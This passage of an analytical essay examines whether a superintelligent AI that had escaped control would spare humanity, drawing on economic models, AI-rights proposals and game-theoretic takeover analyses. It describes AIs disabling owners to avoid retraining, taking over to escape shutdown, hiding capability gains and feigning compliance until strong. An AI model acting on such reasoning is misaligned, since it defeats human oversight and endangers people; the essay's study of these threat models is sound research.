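These delay figures are based on three assumptions: the standard model of cosmology is right about the accelerating expansion of the universe, a month lost at the start sets everything back by a month, and the AI values distant galaxies as much as near ones. Ord finds that the proportional loss is nearly the same for ships travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light.

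Soares is still right that the absolute loss is enormous. Ord estimates that the reachable region contains at least 10²¹ stars, so a month's delay would put at least 17 billion of them out of reach. Ord argues, as he does in *The Precipice* (2020), that humanity should nonetheless look at the relative loss. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

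Which of these numbers matters to an AI depends on how its values add up. A reader of Redwood's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, and the reader thought this would be enough to make it slow its industry down. But 8 billion points is the value of only 8 million stars, and at Ord's rate each second of delay loses more than 6,000 stars. This AI would give up millions of stars to avoid killing everyone, but it would accept a delay of only about twenty minutes, far less than a month.

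An AI that gave human survival a fixed share of its total concern, even one part in a billion, would easily accept the month. "A tiny bit of concern" can describe both kinds of AI, so the small size of *c* is less reassuring than it appears.

### The price of guarding humans

An AI that spared people would also have to stop them from building a rival. Soares's argument that killing them would be easier therefore depends on how many resources the AI would need to guard them.

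In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, judged that several guards per person would use few resources compared with what people need to stay alive. If each person had ten guards, and each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the guards for eight billion people would use 8 trillion watts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

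The guards would use energy, and they could also fail. By the measure used above, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a human-built rival is as bad as 5,000 years of delay. Unless the guards were extraordinarily reliable, the AI would lose far more from the risk of their failure than from their electricity use or the month's wait.

Christiano thinks the guards could be that reliable. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. Most inconveniences would also fall far short of losing everything. The gap in resources supports his view, because people confined to Earth's sunlight would have less than a billionth of the energy available to an AI that captured the rest of the Sun's output. Trying to kill everyone is also risky,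 since the attempt could fail or leave survivors with nothing to lose. Soares's argument is strongest before the AI has such an advantage, when it could not yet put reliable guards everywhere.

### When sparing humans becomes expensive

The small numbers are all for an AI that has already won and has room to expand. At the start of a takeover, nearly everything it depends on would be on Earth, among people who could still damage it. Christiano suggests that a weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might be unable to protect itself from them without killing them. If killing people raised its chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up one percent of everything it hoped to gain, about 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Redwood Research guesses that, if industrial growth did not wipe out humanity, the takeover itself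 would kill about a quarter of all people on average.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disputes the idea that people might die passively as a by-product of industrial growth. He expects them to fight back unless they lose all power almost instantly. If he is right, an AI that started to ruin the climate before it had disarmed people would have to weigh the losses it might suffer in a war. That could lead it to hold back, or to attack first.

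Even a powerful AI could give up a lot by sparing humanity if it has a rival. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every week. If one pauses for four weeks to protect Earth, the other's industry becomes 16 times larger, and the first AI's share of the total falls from a half to a seventeenth. The pause wastes almost none of the universe's resources, but the AI that pauses may lose nearly all of them to its rival. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

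An impatient AI would also lose more by waiting a month. If it discounted the future at 5 percent a year, the delay would take away about 0.4 percent of everything it valued, some 250 million times more than the loss of galaxies.

An AI might fail to spare humanity even if it were willing to give up the resources needed. Redwood observes that people and organisations hardly ever do a good job of pursuing extremely small aims that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI could likewise have a very slight preference for humans to survive and never get around to arranging it. Redwood thinks this is possible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at attending to small matters.

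Finally, the AI might want Earth itself. If it wanted to build Christiano's giant data centre here, other planets and stars would be irrelevant, and sparing Earth could mean giving up most of what it wanted. Even an AI with no attachment to Earth might want it for its material. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. If an AI was short of rock and metal and could not yet travel far, it would give up much more by leaving Earth alone than the sunlight figure suggests.

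## Would it gain more by trading with humans than by taking from them?

A superintelligence would lose nothing overall by sparing humanity if humans supplied it with more than it gave up by leaving them alone. The usual reason for expecting this is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than other producers do. Even someone who is worse at making everything can have a comparative advantage in something. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who could wind yarn faster than an apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because winding would take time away from weaving.

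Yudkowsky, who thinks the principle would not protect humans, gives an example in MIRI's essay about sunlight. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
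| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

In the time each country takes to make ten hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Suppose Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. If Sylvania then trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, each country has the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, with less work than if it had made them all itself.

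If the same reasoning applies to people and machines, a superintelligence would always do better to leave some work to people. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that divides jobs between ten humans and ten far more productive AIs. The humans end up with jobs such as making furniture by hand and giving therapy. Krier accepts that comparative advantage would not be enough to ensure that people flourished. The theory shows only that neither side has to lose by trading, compared with having no dealings at all, and it doesn't address whether one side could gain more by taking from the other.

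### What the theory takes for granted

In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth for wine, and either country could refuse and make both for itself. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a variant in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want the Portuguese to do whatever work they were relatively best at, but could keep everything they produced. Similarly, comparative advantage might determine which jobs a superintelligence gives people without giving it any reason to pay them.

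The theory also takes the workers' existence for granted, although workers have to eat. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul a ton of goods five miles. A tractor can plough five acres or haul a ton 50 miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, since it gives up five miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up ten. If a farmer has three acres to plough each day and gives one to the horse, the tractor has time to haul a ton ten miles further. But if the farmer earns less from those ten miles than the horse costs to keep, the farmer makes more money without the horse.

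For centuries, horses stayed profitable despite new technology. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet England's canals did not reduce the overall demand for horses, because people sent far more goods. Railways ruined the coach services that competed with them, but horses were still needed to take travellers and freight to the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

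The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do almost everything a working horse did. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counted almost 26 million of these animals on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but farmers still replaced the animals. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Greenspun quotes, says there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it "was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

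Yudkowsky says that comparative advantage did not keep horses out of the glue factory, but slaughterhouses killed only a minority of them. Federally inspected plants slaughtered 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, and 49 percent in 1956. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. The population fell mainly because owners did not replace the animals that died, and it has partly recovered because people enjoy riding. An indifferent superintelligence would not be fond of the people it no longer needed.

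A weaker party can also do useful work and still be displaced, if what it occupies is worth more than that work. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if humans could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wanted than it could itself. A rough calculation supports him. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and crops typically store 1 percent or less of it, so feeding a 100-watt human body takes at least 86 square metres. Solar panels that turned 20 percent of the sunlight into electricity could supply about 2,000 watts from the same land. To be worth the space, the person would have to produce more than machines could with 20 times as much power. This would be easier while panels and machines were scarce.

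The history of the Americas shows that trade does not always protect people's land. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, Native American shell beads, as money. The Cherokee sold deerskins to British traders for much of the eighteenth century. In the 1830s, the United States government forced the Cherokee out of the Southeast, where settlers wanted their land for cotton.

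Where conquerors needed labour more than empty land, they had a reason to keep the inhabitants but not to pay them fairly. From the 1570s, Spanish officials forced Andean communities to send men to the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Epidemics killed far more people in the Americas than forced labour or clearing people off land did, so the total fall in population is a poor measure of how often conquest was more profitable than trade.

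Finally, trade can be hard to arrange even when both sides would gain from it. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, inspecting the insides of walls and driving other insects away from crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for $5 worth of sugar. It could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria every day, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We can't force ants to do this work, and Grace thinks we don't trade with them for it because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay.

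Grace thinks the comparison with ants is misleading because a superintelligence could talk to people. Even people with no useful skills could help it by moving out of its way when asked, and asking might take less effort than killing them. But this protects people only if they have somewhere to go. Grace also accepts that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than ants that could communicate would be to us.

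Communication doesn't usually lead humans to trade with animals either. Dogs understand many commands, but people own them and decide which ones may breed. Beekeepers depend on bees for honey and pollination and protect their hives, but they take the honey and decide which colonies to keep. Some wild animals benefit each other without one owning the other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. The wolves seem to catch more rodents when near the monkeys. They would have less reason to spare the young monkeys if they could catch rodents just as easily elsewhere.

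Even when both sides understand each other, supervision can take more effort than the work saves. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared hiring humans to letting a toddler make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's labor is cheap, but an adult has to watch, correct mistakes and perhaps throw the dinner away. A superintelligence would also have to allow for the risk that some of its human workers might sabotage it.

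### Restraint without respect for property

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026, the latest version of a 2025 paper) avoids one of these problems by modeling an AI that can steal. The AI is indifferent to humans and wants their zinc to make paperclips. Thompson starts with humans in a strong position and weakens it from one model to the next. The numbers below are invented, but they follow his ranking of the AI's payoffs.

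| What humans can do | The AI's payoffs | When the AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Steal unpunished: 10. Buy: 5. Steal and be punished: −3. | Punishing the theft costs humans less than putting up with it. |
| Flee to a rival AI | Take everything: 10. Take part: 6. Take what is left after people flee: 2. Buy: 1. | Its discount factor is at least 0.5. |
| Produce less after losing everything | Take everything: 10. Take part: 6. Take what people produce afterwards: 2. Buy: 1. | Its discount factor is at least 0.5. |
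| Produce only what they need until someone pays in advance | Steal a large stock: 10. Buy: 5. Ignore humans: 4. Steal a small stock: 1. | It pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 0.8, and otherwise ignores humans. |

In the first model, the AI considers how humans would respond to a theft. Suppose they would lose 8 from the theft. If they would lose only 4 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they would do so, and the AI would buy the zinc to avoid punishment. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal. The threat has to be credible, meaning that humans would carry it out. Thompson accepts that no threat of punishment would work against an AI much stronger than any government, so the other models don't rely on punishment.

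In the second model, people can move some of their zinc production to the territory of an equally strong rival. The local AI can take everything once, after which many people leave, or it can take a smaller amount every period, which Thompson calls skimming. Let *A* be what it gets by taking everything, *T* what it gets each period by skimming, and *L* what it gets each period after people have left. The AI skims if its discount factor is at least (*A* − *T*) ÷ (*A* − *L*), which here is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Competition between AIs therefore limits how much each one takes, but only if the rival lets people in and takes less from them than the local AI would. Rivals might instead agree to divide up the people and the territory, as colonial powers did.

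The third model has a single AI that nobody can escape. Thompson bases it on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of the stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes everything it can carry, because whatever it leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit that settles and controls a territory does better by taking a regular share, since people who keep nothing have little reason to produce.

For example, suppose people would produce 100 units without tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a 50 percent tax, they would produce 50 and the ruler would take 25. At 90 percent, they would produce 10 and the ruler would take only 9. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce.

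In Thompson's version, the condition for restraint is the same as in the second model. He thinks an AI would easily meet it, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by training them to care only about the near future, since a powerful but impatient AI would take everything at once. He also suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax so that people would invest and produce more.

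Taxing is still theft in this model, and the AI never trades, because buying is always worse for it than taxing. Thompson accepts that the same incentives could make it "a rational slave-owner" that feeds and educates people only as far as this makes them more productive. Humans may therefore survive in this model, but the AI decides how they live.

In the last model, the AI deals with people only once, so it has no interest in their future production. If people produced a large stock of zinc, the AI would steal it, so they make only enough for their own use and offer to produce more if the AI pays first. The AI can't steal this extra zinc because it doesn't exist yet. Buying it is worth 5 to the AI, but the AI has to wait for delivery, so it accepts only if the discounted value is at least the 4 it would get by ignoring people.

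Thompson takes this idea from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, often of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast after a raid, while the villagers could neither move easily nor chase them.

Leeson used reports by about 20 European travellers and found that villagers kept their stocks small and asked for payment in advance. The traders paid in goods such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which the villagers soon used, and then waited months or years while the villagers hunted elephants and gathered rubber. Because the traders had already paid, they also had a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans. By the end of the century, Angola was exporting nearly $4 million worth of goods a year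 from the remote interior.

The credit system did much less to protect villages whose wealth was livestock or slaves, because raiders could seize these immediately. Leeson found few references to such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade. It became common after the authorities banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Villages that could not hide their wealth demanded tribute from caravans that wanted to trade, which helped cover their losses to raiders. Land, sunlight and the material in people's bodies are more like the livestock and slaves than the ivory, because people cannot withhold them by working less.

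A stronger party can also force people to produce what does not exist yet. Between 1885 and 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private colony. His soldiers and company agents held women hostage until the men of their villages brought in enough wild rubber. Many agents earned commissions and had little stake in the villages' future, so their brutality fits Thompson's warning about impatience. But with the women held hostage, the villagers could not refuse to work until they were paid.

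Thompson concludes that the AI has a reason not to take everything unless three conditions all hold: humans cannot credibly threaten to punish it, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient.

### Would human work stay worth having?

The last three models also need a fourth condition: humans can produce something the AI could not get as easily without them. In the third model, the AI loses by taking everything because its income then falls from 6 to 2. Suppose it could instead remove the people, use their land and equipment itself, and get 7 each period. It would then get more in every period by taking everything than by taxing, so even a patient AI would take everything.

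Thompson's other two models also leave out the AI's option of producing the zinc itself. A rival AI that could make its own zinc more cheaply would have no economic reason to take in people who fled. An AI that could get 6 by clearing people away and mining the zinc itself would not pay in advance for a purchase worth 5. His three conditions are therefore not enough to identify when humans would be safe.

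He argues that human output would stay valuable even if an AI were better at making zinc, because the AI's computing power might be worth more in designing tiny machines or solving the problems of travel between stars. The AI would then gain by leaving the zinc to humans. The master weaver employs an apprentice for the same reason, which depends on her having only one pair of hands. If she could buy a winding machine that cost less to run than the apprentice's meals, she could stay at the loom without the apprentice.

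A superintelligence could mine zinc without interrupting its most valuable work by building a simple machine with just enough computing power for the job. It would then compare a human miner with this machine, not with its own time spent on interstellar engineering. If it could make as many such machines as it needed, it would give a person no more than what the suitable machine that used the fewest resources required. The person would still have a comparative advantage in some job, but that work might be worth less than the person's food.

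*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explores this possibility with a simple model in the discussion below the essay. In the model, capital can go into equipment that people use or into machines that work by themselves. As the machines improve, more capital goes into them and people have less equipment to work with. If equipment accounts for a third of the value that people and their equipment produce together, wages fall unless the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them.

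If the first kind improved by 2 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, wages would fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years. If the second kind improved by 30 percent a year, wages would halve in about six years. People could still find work in this model, but their wages would eventually be too low to live on. The result depends on these rates, which nobody knows, and assumes that machines can produce everything people can.

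In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to critics of an earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, who had asked why people would not become as redundant as horses. He expects people to do better, arguing that AI is an imperfect substitute for them, whereas engines could fully replace horses. He also argues that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they will own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things other people make.

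These reasons for optimism about jobs apply to an economy that humans still control, and are much weaker if a superintelligence has taken over. People would then no longer own the AIs or decide how to spend the profits, and the AI might not value things for being made by people. Canals and other technologies also made horses more productive for a long time before later technologies replaced them. Whether AI remains an imperfect substitute for human workers depends on how capable it becomes, and a superintelligence could design machines to do physical work too.

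Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might still harm them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests humans could then pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the greater the harm. But a polluting factory accepts such a payment because its owners can spend the money. Even if people offered everything they had, a self-sufficient AI might want none of it, or might be able to take whatever it wanted. It might also want their land even if it did not want their products.

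Thompson's reasoning is more persuasive for the period soon after an AI escapes human control. The AI would probably have too few robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depended on, so killing the people who ran them would damage its own prospects. This period could be long. In 1940, decades after tractors first went on sale, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

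But being useful during this period would not keep people safe afterward. If human work brought the AI 6 units of income a year and machines could eventually get 7 from the same resources, a patient AI would keep people working while it built the machines. It would then have an economic reason to replace them, unless removing them cost more than the extra income was worth. Something else might still hold it back, such as legal rights it had reason to respect.

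## Could rights, contracts or promises made early bind it later?

The first AIs capable of threatening humanity may be much weaker than a superintelligence. They would run in data centres that people own, and they could lose a fight with humans. Humans would still have leverage over them, and several writers have asked whether humans could use it to set up rights or agreements that a stronger AI would later respect.

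Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who damaged them. They leave aside whether AIs deserve these rights, and point out that corporations already have them. They propose the rights for AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are very roughly human. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control, but it might not survive the attempt. Humans can switch off weaker AIs. If AIs could reliably overpower humanity, Salib and Goldstein think humans would die whether or not they had granted the AIs rights.

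### Why both sides might attack

Under present law, an AI is property. Suppose its goals overlap by 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The company has a reason to retrain or replace the AI, and the police and courts would side with the company. Once retrained or replaced, the AI could not achieve its current goals, so it has a reason to disable the company first, along with anyone who might help the company. Switching the AI off benefits only the company but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

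Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. The payoffs assume that the two sides are equally strong and that striking first brings a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and chose these partly because the prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case to solve.

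Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects humans to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off seems more promising. Suppose the right makes humans treat an obedient AI better, so that it gets 1,500 instead of 0 and they get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting (1,500 instead of 1,000), and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone (3,500 instead of 3,000). This is an equilibrium, but an odd one, because if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

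The arrangement is also fragile. Humans have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, so the right can work only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. Everything the AI gains from the right is a loss to humans, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it.

### How contracts change the game

A mutual promise not to attack would be worthless as a contract, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue, so that nobody could extort favourable terms by threatening to damage it.

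In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade. An attack brings 5,000 if the other side is not attacking, but it ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do best to keep trading. They say a right not to be switched off, by contrast, only moves a fixed amount of value from one side to the other.

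Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the discount factor from one trade to the next is below about 0.9994, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000. With one trade a day, that is a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which a patient AI would easily exceed. Hardly any agent would be patient enough if it traded only once a year. The AI's restraint therefore depends on how much it gains from trade each year compared with what it could seize.

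The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however late it attacks, as if attacking wiped out everything it had earned by trading. An AI that could keep its earnings would compare 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come. Even without discounting, it would attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, no matter how many peaceful trades it had already made. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

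The AI would expect trade to end if human work became worth less than the resources it used. Salib and Goldstein think this depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in things that need few chips, such as energy. If it is short of energy, which people need to live, it has a reason to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a more capable AI might solve the energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But simple machines, like those that could replace human zinc miners, could maintain the servers instead of people.

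Even if trade is worth more than attacking, the two sides may still fight. A side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking than by trading and getting nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Suppose each side chooses once between trading and attacking, and peaceful trade would bring each a total of *V*. Trading is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will also trade is above 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000). Each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade when *V* is 5,001, 50 percent sure when it is 6,000, and about 17 percent sure when it is 10,000.

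Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs rights before they become dangerous. Humans could get more from weak AIs by forcing them to work, so granting them rights instead would be evidence that humans intend to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were later more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But people on both sides could still hurt each other and needed to make a living, so the evidence is more relevant to AIs of moderate power than to a superintelligence.

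### The problem of growing stronger

Even if neither side wants a fight today, the prospect of a change in power can cause one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that war destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders may still fail to agree on one because they have private information about their own strength and reasons to bluff about it. They may also face a commitment problem, where both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would have a reason to break it later.

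Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the rest. Humans now have an 80 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 64 to them and 16 to the AI. In a few years, their chance will fall to 10 percent, and war will be worth 8 to them and 72 to the AI.

The AI offers to let humans keep 70 forever if they leave it alone. Both sides would do better than if they fought now, since humans would get 70 instead of 64 and the AI would get 30 instead of 16. But once the AI is stronger, it will not settle for 30 when it can get 72 by fighting. Humans can then expect to keep 28 at most, so they do better to fight now, while war is worth 64 to them. The deal fails even if the AI is sincere when it makes the offer, because nothing would hold the AI to it later.

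The AI could solve the problem by giving humans something valuable in advance that it couldn't take back, such as cures for people who are already ill. In the example, this would have to be worth at least 36. An AI that was still weak might not have that much to give. It would also know that humans had a reason to attack, so it might hide how fast it was improving, or strike first if it thought it could win.

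Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism explains wars to stop a rising power, wars in which striking first is a big advantage, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power. His example of the last kind is Czechoslovakia, which Hitler's opponents bargained over at Munich in 1938. Computing power could be similar. Each contract that pays an AI in computing power may leave both sides richer but also make the AI harder to resist next time.

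Salib and Goldstein think contracts largely avoid the commitment problem because both sides gain from them. This is true only as long as the AI would gain more from future trade than from using its new strength. They accept that an AI of moderate power might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to cooperate. To prevent this, they propose making its rights conditional on duties. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. It would have no right to privacy or to make unlimited copies of itself.

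Unlike an AI with no rights, an AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would base each fine on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had done no harm yet. But someone has to notice the violation and collect the fine. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AIs' abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. A sudden increase could make an AI too strong to punish before anyone knew it had broken the rules.

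### When would an AI rather fight?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, by Denis Saklakov, models an AI's choice between staying under human control and taking over. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period it runs, and it discounts future reward by a factor of γ per period. While humans control it, they have a probability *p* of shutting it down permanently in each period. If it takes over, it loses that period's reward and a further *C*, then runs forever.

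If the AI complies, its expected reward is 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it takes over, its reward is γ ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*. It therefore takes over if *C* is less than γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). The table gives this threshold for two discount factors. A negative threshold means the AI would not take over even if *C* were zero and it lost only the one period's reward.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Threshold for *C* if γ = 0.99 | Threshold for *C* if γ = 0.9 |
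|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | −0.9 |
| 1% | 48.75 | −0.2 |
| 10% | 89.8 | 3.74 |

With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, the more patient AI would give up nearly 49 periods' worth of reward to be safe, while the less patient one would comply. If taking over meant losing only the one period's reward, an AI facing the same chance of shutdown would take over whenever its discount factor was above about 0.91.

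The table also shows how fear can make conflict more likely. If nervous humans raise the chance of shutdown from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the patient AI becomes willing to give up six times as much to take over. Saklakov proves that peace is not an equilibrium when both sides know the AI would lose nothing by taking over. In that case, humans will try to shut the AI down before it acts.

In Saklakov's model, the AI never takes over when there is no chance of shutdown, so a credible right not to be switched off would be enough to prevent a takeover. Salib and Goldstein found that such a right changes little. Saklakov's AI gains only safety by attacking, while Salib and Goldstein's also gains the resources that humans would have used. An AI that always had a use for more resources would therefore still have a motive to attack even if it were safe from shutdown.

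Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI facing a 1 percent risk would need at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. The period of human leverage therefore looks safer than it does in the table.

However, the AI in this model never gets stronger, so it takes over either at once or not at all. A real AI might improve. Suppose taking over would lower its payoff by 60 now but by only 40 after a few upgrades. With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, it would comply now and take over later. Until then it would behave just like an AI that intended to comply forever, so humans could not tell which kind they had, even after years of good behaviour.

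### Would it keep its word?

Humans might try to get round this by making the AI promise to behave well once it is strong. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. They think humans should refuse, because neither honour nor any practical reason would lead the AI to keep its side of the deal.

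Yudkowsky and Soares see human honour as a by-product of evolution. Keeping promises earns people a good reputation, which is useful when they deal with each other repeatedly. But the benefits come much later, and evolution could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than brains that kept promises only when a reputation was at stake. As a result, people sometimes keep promises to those who can no longer help or harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same dislike. Even among humans, honour has often failed when one side was much more powerful, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

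An AI that learns from human writing, and that a company then trains to be honest, is more likely to acquire something like honour than this comparison with evolution suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals for this reason. But they expect the resemblance to break down as an AI becomes superintelligent. They compare the stronger AI to an adult who feels no obligation to keep a promise made at age four. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction on a superintelligence.

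The more the AI would have to give up to keep a promise, the stronger its disposition to keep promises would need to be. Even a weak disposition might be enough if it had promised to leave Earth its sunlight, since it would give up very little, but a promise to spend a tenth of the universe on humans would require a much stronger one.

The practical argument is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a reckless developer is two months from building a second AI, which would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI and the humans badly need each other, because it needs them to release it and they need its help. Even if it could bind itself to a promise, the humans could not tell whether it had. It might be lying, or it might be wrong about what it would want after becoming far more intelligent.

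They compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. Honest sellers exist, but a buyer who can't recognise them can't benefit from their honesty. Clever sellers who notice this will offer broken cars. If the AI offers a tool for checking its honesty, humans have the same problem deciding whether to trust the tool.

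If humans could reliably predict what an AI would do as a superintelligence, they could release only AIs that would keep their word, and an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to become one that would keep its word. But humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to make such bargains.

### Would AIs need property law themselves?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even an AI that cared nothing for promises might respect humans' property if it depended on the same rules to protect its own. He imagines many AIs that own things, trade and invest. If some of them seized everything humans owned, the others would have to worry about being next. They would invest less, and there would be less for anyone to buy.

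Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that they care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the government nationalised industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from the policy.

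Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that human work will stay valuable, since people could live off their investments, as some already do. He describes existing property law as a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to follow it. A man selling ice cream on a beach is far less powerful and sophisticated than Amazon, but he is safe from it because the same rule covers both.

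Assadi says his argument would fail if a single superintelligence had no other agents to deal with, if AIs were so good at coordinating that they didn't need property law, or if they settled on a rule that protected only AIs. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AIs will improve their own software so quickly that one could leap ahead of everyone else. He bases this personal guess on data he calls extremely noisy.

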